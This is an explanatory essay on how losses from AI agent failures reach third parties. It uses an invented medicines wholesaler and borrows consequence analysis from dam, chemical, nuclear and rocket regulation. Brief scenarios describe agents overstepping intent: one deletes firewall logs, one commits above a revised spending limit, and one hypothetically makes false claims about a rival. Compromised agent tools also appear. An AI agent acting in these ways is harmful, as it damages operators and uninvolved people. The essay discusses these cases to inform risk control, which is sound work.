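# Who bears the consequences when an AI agent's failure spreads downstream

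## AI agents and the chains they act in

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a software loop, in which it plans, acts through other programs, observes the result and continues until it finishes the task. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) lists booking appointments, checking stock and drafting emails among the jobs that Australian organisations already give to agents. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. An agent's mistakes can cost its operator money, but losses can also spread to the operator's customers and suppliers, and then to their own customers and suppliers, including people who never chose to use the agent and may not know that it exists.

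Who loses what when an AI agent fails is a separate question from how often it fails. Answering it in advance requires some knowledge of how agents act and of what lies between their actions and the people those actions affect.

### The agent loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its available tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. They use "plans" to mean only that the software produces output we would call planning in a person. Other accounts divide the loop slightly differently. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, lists gathering context, taking action and verifying results, while *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds a memory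 that the agent updates as it goes. In all of these accounts, the outcome of one action shapes the next, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for its user.

The model is only one part of an AI agent. A program that Reid and colleagues call the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The harness can also pause this loop at a checkpoint until a person approves the next step. Other software gives the model its tools, the programs and services it can call on, such as a web search, a stock database, an email account or a payment system.

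An agent's permissions determine which tools it may use, which records it may read or change, and how much it may spend, so they also limit the damage it can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and whose operator lets it write to any file on the company's devices. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because nothing in its permissions prevents it.

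The observing step depends on the feedback the agent receives. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best at writing software, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Errors are harder to detect when an agent buys goods. A supplier's computer will confirm an order for 20 boxes just as it confirms one for 200, and the agent sees only the confirmation. If the agent ordered 20 when it should have ordered 200, someone discovers the shortage on a shelf days or weeks later.

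### An invented example: the medicines wholesaler

Suppose a medicines wholesaler uses an AI agent to place its purchase orders. The wholesaler supplies 40 pharmacies, ten of which have no other supplier. Each of those ten has 50 patients who take one particular medicine, so 500 people depend on this wholesaler's orders for it.

The agent reads stock levels and recent sales from the wholesaler's database, works out what will run short, sends an order to the manufacturer and reads the confirmation. Then it moves on to the next product.

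| Who | Place in the chain | Chose to use the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Built the model and sells access to it | Chose to sell the model, but did not choose this use |
| Wholesaler | Operator: put the agent to work and set its permissions | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Receives the orders and ships the medicine | No |
| 30 pharmacies | Buy from the wholesaler and from at least one other | No |
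| 10 pharmacies | Buy only from the wholesaler | No |
| 500 patients | Take the medicine and collect it from those 10 pharmacies | No |

The wholesaler alone decided to use an agent for this work. The pharmacies agreed to buy medicines from the wholesaler, but not to how it orders them. A pharmacist could at least ask how it orders them, while a patient may never have heard of the wholesaler.

Businesses are already close to this arrangement. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* describes an agent, introduced in November 2026, that drafts orders from suppliers' documents, which staff can then review. The Australian wholesaler Metcash is exploring agents that would automate retailers' ordering, according to iTnews' *Metcash exploring agentic AI to automate retail ordering*. The invented wholesaler goes further than GrubMarket by letting the agent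 place the order itself.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether restocking a warehouse is low-risk depends on how a mistake would affect the ten pharmacies and their patients, and the agent's permissions contain no information about them. The wholesaler could easily judge the task low-risk because the work is routine and repetitive, and a mistake means, for the wholesaler, a late delivery and an awkward phone call.

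### Tool chains and supply chains

A tool chain is the sequence of programs, services and other agents through which an agent's action takes effect. For example, when a wholesaler's agent writes an order, the wholesaler's purchasing software turns it into a standard message and sends it to the manufacturer, whose system reserves the stock and prints a packing list. Each program takes the previous one's output as its input.

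Information can be lost when one AI agent passes a task to another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence, which is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong city. Neither agent obviously malfunctions, but the booking agent cannot tell that anything is missing. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would have seen the empty fields, stopped and asked for the missing details.

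This kind of reliance can also build up without anyone deciding on it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

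A supply chain is made of firms and people who depend on one another's goods, services, data or models. In the example, it runs from the manufacturer through the wholesaler and the pharmacies to the patients. A fault in this chain is a missing box of tablets, while a fault in the tool chain is a wrong message. The tool chain works in seconds and leaves logs that an engineer can read. The supply chain works over days, and tracing it means finding out who buys from whom and who could buy elsewhere. The wholesaler's engineers might know every program the order passes through without knowing that ten pharmacies have no other supplier.

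The two chains connect when the manufacturer accepts the order. Until then, the wholesaler can delete it. Once accepted, the order is a commitment, and the manufacturer starts to allocate stock, ship goods or hire its own subcontractors. The wholesaler can no longer undo the order alone, which Reid and colleagues call "cross-boundary irreversibility". It has to rely on the manufacturer's cooperation, the dispute terms of a contract or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agent. An order that the agent fails to place is harder still to notice, because it creates no commitment and no message. By the time anyone sees the gap, the manufacturer may have sold the stock to someone else.

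The chains also extend upstream, because operators buy much of their tool chain from suppliers. The wholesaler rents its model from a developer and may buy the rest of the agent from a software firm. A weakness in any of these products becomes a weakness in how the wholesaler orders medicine. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects an outside firm's scheduling component to its customer-service agent without a proper review, and an attacker who compromises the component reaches billing and refunds.

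Agents can also extend their own tool chains by buying software. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies can now give an agent a budget and rules and let it choose software to buy from Amazon's marketplace. The agent is then a customer in the supply chain, and it may go on to use the software it buys as a tool.

### How far the operator's control reaches

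The wholesaler can quickly change its own agent's instructions, but not those of the manufacturer's agent. This limit is the main subject of the report by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared in August 2026 for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. Reid and colleagues sort uses of agents into three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

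Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own line of claims-processing agents. The operator sets each agent's goals and permissions and controls the network or file system through which the agents affect one another. It can test the whole system before use, read all the logs, and return the agents to an earlier saved state when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues also include cases where the operator rents the model from an outside developer, because they treat the operator and its vendor as jointly running one agent. The operator has full authority over the agents, but they can act faster than its staff can review them.

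Under "federated governance", several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Some of these rules are set by contract, which can cover each party's obligations, how disputes are handled and how liability is divided. Others are built into shared infrastructure such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. Each operator still governs its own agents but cannot inspect anyone else's, and its logs cover only its own systems unless the shared rules provide for combining logs across operators.

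A purchasing case in the report shows what the operator loses. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the beginning, closes the deal at a price above the new limit. Because the deal involves an outside seller, the company can't resolve the mistake internally, and its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The company could have made its agent confirm the limit before committing. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but the marketplace would have had to provide it.

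In "open environments", agents interact without a common authority. Reid and colleagues advise operators to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. An operator still controls its own agent's tools and tasks and can decide which services the agent may deal with. It can also adopt voluntary standards, such as those for proving an agent's identity, but it cannot make others adopt them. In the report's hypothetical example, a purchasing agent picks up a product-comparison tool from a public directory. If the tool skews its comparisons, no review board will remove it, and the buyer has nowhere to seek redress. Other agents increasingly write such tools. In research from the UK's AI Security Institute that Reid and colleagues cite, the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

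Much of this is not yet happening in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and that public-facing agents mostly had narrow, tightly controlled jobs. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people.

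The setting can change without the operator doing anything. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open setting by choosing to operate there. But they also caution that a system built to deal with human suppliers or customers leaves the singular setting once one of those people starts using an agent. The caution seems the better guide, because an operator can choose its own agents but may not learn that a supplier or customer has started using one.

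The wholesaler could be in any of the three settings. If the manufacturer handles orders with staff and ordinary software, the wholesaler governs the only agent in the chain. If the manufacturer uses its own agent to handle orders under a standing supply agreement, the two firms are in the federated setting. If the wholesaler's agent searches the web for scarce stock from unknown sellers, it is in the open setting.

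The setting makes less difference to the pharmacies and patients than one might expect. The report concentrates on dealings between agents and on who can control them, but the pharmacies and patients run no agents and would not be party to any of the agreements. Even under singular governance, where the wholesaler has the most control over its agent, that control does not give the ten pharmacies a second supplier.

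## Consequence as a quantity separate from the chance of failure

Having a second supplier can greatly reduce the harm to a pharmacy's patients when a wholesaler's AI agent drops an order, without changing how often the agent drops orders. Engineers who work on dams, chemical plants, reactors and rockets have long treated the chance of a failure and its consequences separately, and an operator can borrow their methods for an AI agent.

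### Three questions about risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. The analyst gives every scenario a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*. The risk is then the whole list of these triplets:

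R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Without the probabilities, the list contains only pairs (s, x) of a scenario and its consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick call the hazard. They write that the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowing boat and small on a liner like the Queen Elizabeth. In their terms, a consequence analysis is a study of the hazard.

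People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading, because multiplying the two can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. Two possible failures of the wholesaler's agent illustrate the problem.

### Two failures with the same expected loss

In failure A, the agent places the same order twice, and the wholesaler loses £20,000 on stock it cannot sell. In failure B, the agent leaves one medicine out of an order and nobody notices until the ten pharmacies run out, so 500 patients go without it. Going without a medicine has no market price, so the figure of £4,000 per patient is only there to make the arithmetic possible.

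| | Failure A: duplicated order | Failure B: dropped order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any month | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss if it happens | £20,000 | 500 × £4,000 = £2,000,000 |
| Who bears the loss | The wholesaler | The patients |
| Expected loss per month | £200 | £200 |

The last row multiplies probability by damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, does the same for a single scenario. A manager who saw only the last row would have no reason to treat the two failures differently.

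Over ten years, the wholesaler has about a 70% chance of seeing failure A (duplicated orders) at least once, and about a 1% chance of seeing failure B (dropped orders). It will probably learn about duplicated orders from experience, but it will have to learn about dropped ones some other way. If 1,000 such wholesalers used the same agent, one of them would see failure B about every ten months.

People also care about the size of an accident in itself. *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a set of slides on rocket safety from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that society often tolerates ten accidents with one casualty each better than one accident with ten casualties. The agency calls this "catastrophe-aversion".

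Expected loss also leaves out who suffers. The wholesaler chose the agent and saves money by using it, so it is somewhat fair that it pays for duplicated orders. The patients harmed by failure B get none of the savings, and this would be true even if the failure cost them only £20,000.

Kaplan and Garrick let the damage *x* be several numbers, for example when an accident causes both deaths and property loss. The same method can record each party's loss separately. If the first number is the wholesaler's loss and the second is the patients', failure A becomes (20,000, 0) and failure B becomes (0, 2,000,000), leaving aside the wholesaler's own small loss in the second case. Adding the two numbers requires a judgement about how much a patient's loss counts relative to a firm's, and keeping them separate makes that judgement explicit.

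### Conditional consequence

Conditional consequence is the expected harm given that a failure has happened. For a failure F, it equals the part of the expected loss that comes from F, divided by the probability of F:

E[C | F] = (expected loss from F) ÷ P(F)

For failure A this is £200 ÷ (1/100), or £20,000. For failure B it is £200 ÷ (1/10,000), or £2,000,000. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a circular for rocket operators, uses the same formula to avoid depending on the rocket's probability of failure. An analyst doesn't have to start from the expected loss. The wholesaler can count the pharmacies and patients downstream and arrive at £2,000,000 without knowing how often its agent drops an order.

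The result excludes the chance of the failure itself, but it is still an average over everything that might follow, so it depends on how likely each outcome is. If there were a 50% chance that a pharmacist would spot the gap in time to find the medicine elsewhere, the conditional consequence of failure B would be £1,000,000.

The conditional consequence also depends on how the analyst groups failures. When the FAA combines two events, it weights each one's conditional consequence by its probability. Suppose the wholesaler treats failures A and B as a single failure called "ordering error". The conditional consequence is then £400 ÷ 0.0101, or about £39,600. This is far below the £2,000,000 loss because duplicated orders are so much more common. The FAA's remedy is to calculate each type of failure separately, normally for every second of flight. The wholesaler should likewise separate dropped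 orders from duplicated ones. It should also separate medicines that ten pharmacies can get nowhere else from medicines with other sources.

### Dams, chemicals, reactors and rockets

US dam regulators sort dams by what would happen if they failed. Under the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998), an analyst assumes that a dam has broken or that someone has released water by mistake, then estimates the deaths, economic loss, environmental damage and disruption to essential services. The dam's condition doesn't affect the rating, so a sound new dam above a town has a "high" hazard potential, while a crumbling one above empty fields may have a "low" one. The United States had about 16,745 high-hazard-potential dams as of 2025, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*.

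A dam is in the high class if its failure would probably kill at least one person. It is in the low class if the losses would fall mainly on the owner's property, and in the significant class if its failure would probably kill nobody but would do wider damage. The classes therefore depend partly on who bears the loss. By these standards, failure A is low, while failure B is at least significant, and high if going without the medicine would probably kill someone. Regulators set stricter design standards for dams in higher classes. Hawaii's regulator also uses the classes to decide which safety work comes first and which dams must meet additional requirements, according to Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential*.

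FEMA counts only the harm that the failure adds. If a flood would have covered a field anyway, the dam's failure did not cause that loss. Similarly, if a medicine is already scarce and 100 of the 500 patients would have gone without it, failure B accounts for the other 400. FEMA also does not lower its estimate of the harm on the assumption that people will evacuate, because it does not want emergency plans to replace good construction. And if one dam's collapse would break another downstream, the first dam must be classed at least as high as the second.

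Chemical sites in the United States that hold more than a set quantity of certain substances must work out how far an accidental release would travel. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for chemical distributors, tells firms to assume that the largest single vessel or pipe loses everything in it. They must also assume that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, at ground level and in light wind. Firms need not identify a possible cause and may not take likelihood into account. They then calculate the distance at which the cloud becomes too thin to cause serious injury. Nine tonnes (20,000 lb) of sulphur dioxide would travel about 11 miles over open country but only 4.5 miles in a built-up area, where obstacles stir the air and dilute the gas faster.

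The firm may count passive safeguards (those that work without people or power, such as a low wall around a tank) but not active ones, such as automatic valves and sprays. In the wholesaler's case, spare stock on a pharmacy's shelf is a passive safeguard because it protects patients even if nobody notices the dropped order, while an alert that staff must read and act on is an active one.

The calculated distance helps to decide how closely the EPA regulates the site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, a process qualifies for the least strict of three programmes only if the worst-case release would not reach any "public receptor", such as a home, school or hospital. The firm must also have coordinated with local emergency services. The only condition based on past reliability is that the process must have gone five years without an accident that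 caused off-site death, injury or environmental clean-up.

Nuclear engineers estimate consequence separately from probability, then combine the two. They divide a full risk assessment of a reactor into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core, and Level 2 estimates how often, and how much, radioactive material would escape. Level 3 calculates the effects an escape would have on people, land and the economy around the plant, using data on weather, population and evacuation. The analysts then combine these effects with the frequencies from the first two levels. The results can inform emergency planning and decisions about whether a safety improvement is worth its cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US nuclear regulators also use limits on acceptable risk to determine which safety measures are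 adequate.

A failure can be very unlikely and still have a high chance of being severe if it happens. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by rail. The chance that a 1,000-mile shipment would expose anybody to even the smallest dose in the table was about 1.2 in 100,000. The chance that it would expose at least 1,000 people to a hundred times that dose was about 0.6 in 100,000, roughly half as large. So if a shipment did expose anybody, there was about an even chance that it would give at least 1,000 people the larger dose.

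US rules for commercial rocket launches limit the expected harm from a launch and separately address the harm expected if a failure occurs. The FAA (2026) announced that all commercial launch licences have come under one rule, Part 450, since March 2026. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, caps the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public at 1 in 10,000 per launch, with the chance of failure included. A separate provision covers accidents with large consequences. For each phase of flight, the operator must be able to abort the flight, demonstrate sufficient reliability, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 in 1,000 conditional expected casualties, meaning the number expected if that failure occurs.

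To calculate that last figure, the analyst assumes a particular failure, such as a loss of thrust or an explosion, at a particular moment. A computer simulates at least 300 ways the rocket might then fly and break up. For each group of fragments and each populated area, the analyst multiplies the chance of an impact there by the number of fragments, the number of people and the chance that a person is seriously hurt, then adds up the results. The total includes only people in "uncontrolled areas", which exclude land that the operator controls or that others control by agreement.

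If the figure is above 1 in 1,000 and the operator cannot demonstrate enough reliability, the rocket needs a flight safety system, which can stop the rocket by cutting its thrust or destroying it. Above 1 in 100, the system must meet a stricter standard. The calculation leaves out any such system because the result is used to decide whether the rocket needs one.

A rocket can meet the first limit and still exceed the second. Suppose one fails once in 1,000 launches and seriously hurts 0.05 people on average when it does. Its expected casualties are 0.00005 per launch, half of what the first limit allows, but the average of 0.05 per failure is 50 times the second limit.

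### What an operator can find out in advance

An operator would do well to start with consequences if it can learn more about them than about failure rates, as it usually can when failures are rare. The FAA calculates that a rocket would need 87,000 flights without a failure to show a failure rate of 8 in a million with just 50% confidence. By March 2026 the agency had licensed a little over 900 launches and 54 re-entries, according to the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026).

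By the same arithmetic, the wholesaler would need about 6,900 months, or nearly 580 years, without a dropped order to show with 50% confidence that the chance of failure B is no higher than 1 in 10,000 a month. It could pool records with other firms or simulate months of orders. But a simulation measures the failure rate only under the conditions the testers thought to include, and the rate may change when the developer updates the model.

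Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that estimates of risk from the most advanced AI models were "still highly unreliable". They advised companies to rely mainly on a model's capabilities, which are easier to evaluate. They were concerned with dangers such as biological weapons, for which hardly any record exists. A firm whose agent places thousands of orders a month can better measure the agent's common mistakes, so their argument applies much better to failures like B than to those mistakes.

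The wholesaler set its agent's permissions itself and can read them today. Finding out which pharmacies depend on the wholesaler takes more work, because sales records show who buys the medicine but not who could buy it elsewhere. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he had no idea that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. A wholesaler that has never asked pharmacies about second suppliers is in much the same position, though it could find out with 40 phone calls.

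Some decisions about permissions can be made from the conditional consequence alone. If two settings let the agent work equally well and fail equally often, the one with the smaller conditional consequence is better at any failure rate above zero. This condition doesn't always hold, because a narrower setting can cause failures of its own. For example, an agent that cannot see the pharmacies' stock levels may order less accurately.

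For other decisions, the wholesaler only needs to know whether the chance of failure is above or below a threshold. Suppose a clerk could prevent failure B completely by checking the order for this one medicine, at a cost of £100 a month. On expected loss alone, the check is worth buying if the chance of failure B is above £100 ÷ £2,000,000, or 1 in 20,000 a month. For a £100 check that prevents failure A, the threshold is 1 in 200.

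Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, and when data are insufficient, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". The clerk's case is compatible with this view, because the wholesaler still has to estimate how often its agent drops orders, though a rough estimate will do.

### Where to stop imagining

Someone imagining a worst case can always add another misfortune. The dropped order might coincide with a factory fire, a national shortage and a strike by delivery drivers. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst case, the most harmful accident physically possible, from the worst credible case, the most harmful one that is reasonably believable.

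Each field has a convention for limiting what it counts when assessing consequences. FEMA considers only "probable" scenarios and excludes the occasional passer-by on the riverbank. The EPA counts the contents of one vessel or pipe and excludes anything that might drain from connected equipment. The FAA sets no minimum probability, but it covers only failures that a methodical review of the whole system can identify, and it does not accept brainstorming as a method. Limits based on words like "probable" and "credible" make the assessment depend on likelihood again, whereas the EPA's limit can be determined by looking at the equipment.

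An operator can set a limit like the EPA's by assuming the largest single action that the agent's permissions allow. This works for failure A because a spending limit caps the cost of a duplicated order, but it doesn't cap the loss in failure B, where the agent never places the order. That loss depends on how many people need the medicine and how long the gap goes unnoticed. For failure B, the wholesaler could instead assume that nobody notices until the shelves are empty.

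None of these conventions covers failures that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimating its probability, partly from the fact that no such scenario has occurred yet. This helps less with consequences, since it is hard to say who would bear the loss from a failure that nobody has described.

### When likelihood cannot be left out

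The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an advisory group of industry and government members, strongly objects to the launch rule. A re-entry vehicle, such as a capsule returning from orbit, may have to cross populated land to reach its landing site. The committee points out that such a vehicle will exceed the conditional limit however reliable it is, because the calculation leaves out reliability. Destroying the vehicle in flight would only scatter debris. Operators therefore routinely seek waivers, which the committee considers a burden with no benefit to public safety. It wants operators to show instead that the risk of a high-consequence event is "extremely remote". The limit was still in the regulations in August 2026.

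Companies that hold launch licences stand to gain from a looser rule, but the reasoning is sound, because operators get no credit for reliability under a measure that leaves it out. The committee also accepts that the present options can work well for ordinary vertical launches, where the operator can add a flight safety system. This suggests that conditional consequence is useful for showing where a safeguard is needed, but is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow an activity that no available safeguard would make harmless. Restocking a warehouse is more like the vertical launch, since the wholesaler can add an approval step or pay for spare stock.

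An operator who studies only worst cases could still neglect smaller, more frequent losses. The chemical rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, therefore requires at least one additional scenario that is more likely than the worst case, such as a split hose or a leaking valve. The wholesaler could likewise study both a dropped order that nobody notices and one that someone notices after two days.

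### Reliability and wider permissions

The chance of failure and its consequence are also linked in practice, because people trust reliable machines with tasks where failure would do more harm. For example, small aircraft in the United States have about 8 fatal accidents per million flights, according to the FAA, and each fatal accident kills about 0.01 people on the ground on average. Airliners have about 0.8 fatal accidents per million flights, and each kills about one person on the ground on average. The FAA says airliners are allowed to fly over the most crowded parts of large cities because of their rigorous safety programmes and backup systems.

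Airliners are ten times as reliable per flight, but each fatal accident is a hundred times as deadly to people below. Multiplying the chance of a fatal accident by the ground deaths per accident gives about 0.8 expected ground deaths per million flights for airliners and 0.08 for small aircraft. An airliner carries many more passengers, which may justify the difference, but its greater reliability does not make its flights safer for the people below.

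The same could happen to the wholesaler. If its agent became ten times less likely to drop an order, the wholesaler might let it order 20 such medicines together instead of one. A single dropped order would then leave out all 20. If 500 patients depend on each medicine, the conditional consequence would rise from £2 million to £40 million, and the expected loss would double to £400 a month despite the lower failure rate. Staff who have not seen a mistake for years may also check less often, so the next one lasts longer.

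If the wholesaler tracked only the failure rate, all of this would look like progress. The link between the two quantities is a reason to calculate them separately and to recalculate both when either changes. FEMA's guidelines call for reviewing each dam's class at every scheduled inspection, or at least every five years, partly because people build downstream. An operator can widen an agent's permissions in an afternoon, so it would need to redo the calculation before each change takes effect. It would also need to check on its dependants periodically, because a pharmacy can lose its second supplier without the wholesaler changing anything.

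## Third parties who were never consulted

A wholesaler that phones its pharmacies to ask about second suppliers collects information but does not ask whether they accept its AI agent. It does not phone the 500 patients at all. Whether it owes either group more than this depends partly on that group's relationship to the decision to use the agent.

### Five classes of bearer

A bearer is a person or group harmed by a failure. The table sorts bearers by their relation to that decision.

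| Class of bearer | Relation to the decision | In the medicines example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Makes it | The wholesaler |
| User | Gives the agent tasks or works with its output | The wholesaler's purchasing staff |
| Contract partner | Deals with the operator and can try to negotiate terms | The manufacturer, the AI developer and the 40 pharmacies |
| Dependant of a partner | Relies on a partner but has no contract with the operator | The 500 patients |
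| Stranger | Has no dealings with the operator or its partners | A patient elsewhere whose pharmacy runs out because some of the 500 go there for tablets |

A third party is anyone who bears the consequences of the agent's failure but neither runs nor uses the agent and did not agree to its use. Contract partners can therefore be third parties, as the pharmacies are here. If a pharmacy signed a contract with a clause about the agent, it would no longer be a third party, but its patients still would be.

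When the agent finds a cheaper source of a medicine and a rival wholesaler loses a sale as a result, the rival is not a bearer under this definition. There was no failure, because the agent did what its operator intended and was entitled to authorise. If the agent instead falsely told pharmacies that the rival's tablets were unsafe, the rival would be a third party. That would be a failure even if the operator had asked for it, because the operator has no right to authorise such a claim.

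In the second case, a clinic's agent deletes a database containing a woman's medical records. She may have signed a form that lets the clinic store her data, but that doesn't mean she agreed to give an agent permission to delete it. She is a third party even if she doesn't find out about the deletion for years. If the clinic restores a backup before anyone needs the records, she bears none of the consequences.

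The third case is an insurer that covers the wholesaler's losses. If the policy covers AI agents by name, the insurer agreed to their use and is not a third party. If the wholesaler bought the policy before it had an agent, and the policy doesn't mention software, the insurer agreed to cover the firm's mistakes without knowing that an agent might cause them. Under the definition, the insurer is then strictly a third party, which seems odd for a firm that trades in risk and can change its terms at the next renewal. The definition only identifies who did not agree, and doesn't measure how much protection they deserve.

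### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson developed a three-party model for judging whether a risk is fair to the people exposed to it. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) explains the model and applies it to nuclear power. The three parties are the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the risk-exposed, and one person can hold more than one role. An analyst still estimates probabilities and consequences as usual, but also asks seven questions about how the parties relate to one another. The table gives the answers for the 500 patients.

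| Question | Answer for the patients |
|---|---|
| How far do the exposed people benefit from the exposure? | They get none of the wholesaler's savings |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Probably not, since the wholesaler saves money and the patients could lose their medicine |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, for example if the wholesaler paid for spare stock |
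| How far do the exposed people decide on the exposure? | Not at all |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | No, and most have never heard of the wholesaler |
| Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, including people who will start taking the medicine next year |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes |

The answers would be different for the pharmacies. A pharmacist who chose to use only one of several possible suppliers has contributed to the exposure, and may have received a discount for it, but a pharmacist in a remote town with only one supplier had no choice.

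Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that paying people to accept a risk can look like bribery, and that the decision-maker could offer something in kind instead. Spare stock is a good example because it also reduces the harm. They add that decision-makers who profit from other people's exposure may lose the public's trust.

What counts as fair depends on the moral theory the analyst adopts, and the questions don't produce a score. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand favour the economist Amartya Sen's approach of judging a distribution by what it leaves people able to do. By that standard, a £4,000 payment may not compensate for the loss to a patient who cannot work without the tablets.

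Hansson (2018), *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, presents a later version of the method that includes a step to look for ethically problematic combinations of roles. The wholesaler in the medicines example plausibly has such a combination, since it decides and benefits while bearing almost none of the risk. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand say the main responsibility for nuclear safety should rest with whoever both benefits from an activity and decides to start it. By that principle, the wholesaler would bear more responsibility than the AI developer, which profits from selling access to the model but did not choose this use.

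### A cost outside the bargain

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside the deal that produced it. The wholesaler agrees on one price with the pharmacies and another with the AI developer. The patients take part in neither deal, so neither price needs to reflect what they might lose.

This can stop the wholesaler from buying a safeguard that is worth its price. The clerk's monthly check costs £100 and would spare the patients an expected loss of £200. Suppose that a dropped order would also cost the wholesaler £10,000 in lost sales and refunds. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of that each month, the wholesaler's own expected loss is £1 a month. The check would then prevent £201 of expected losses for £100, but if the wholesaler counts only its own money, it won't pay £100 to save £1.

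Each patient's expected loss is 40p a month, and 20p from each would pay for the check. But the patients don't know about the agent, and nobody can collect the money. The pharmacies could demand the check in their contracts, though they would be bargaining mainly over their own lost sales, and ten of them have no other wholesaler.

An activity can be unfair even when its total benefits outweigh its total harms. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the harm to health. The people who live nearby suffer all of that harm and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. An analyst who only compares the totals would approve the factory. Similarly, if the agent saves the wholesaler £3,000 a month, its use passes that test with or without the clerk's check.

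### From a right against risk to a claim to be consulted

Hansson objects to adding up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still choose the second option, to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. Many readers will reject that conclusion because of the nine extra expected deaths, but they can still accept that how a risk is distributed matters as well as its size.

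He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to a risk of harm through the actions of others. *Prima facie* means that the right holds unless something overrides it. Hansson calls the question of when that happens the "exemption problem", and he tries out four rules for solving it:

1. The risk is acceptable if a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it. The wholesaler passes if it saves more than the patients' expected loss of £200 a month.
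2. The risk is acceptable only if a greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs it. The wholesaler fails, but so does almost everyone who drives a car past a stranger.
3. The risk is also acceptable if several people bear the same risk under a shared system and the exposed person gains from that system overall. Drivers now pass, because they expose one another to the same danger and each of them gains from being able to drive. The wholesaler still fails, because the patients get nothing from the system that exposes them.
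4. The risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. People can then exchange different risks. Someone may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while other people live beside the factory that makes the things she does buy.

The wholesaler might pass under the fourth rule if the patients gain enough from other firms' use of agents, for example through cheaper food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that the system should be equitable, and that it may need to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. This matters for the patients because healthy people also get the cheaper food but don't depend on anyone's orders for tablets.

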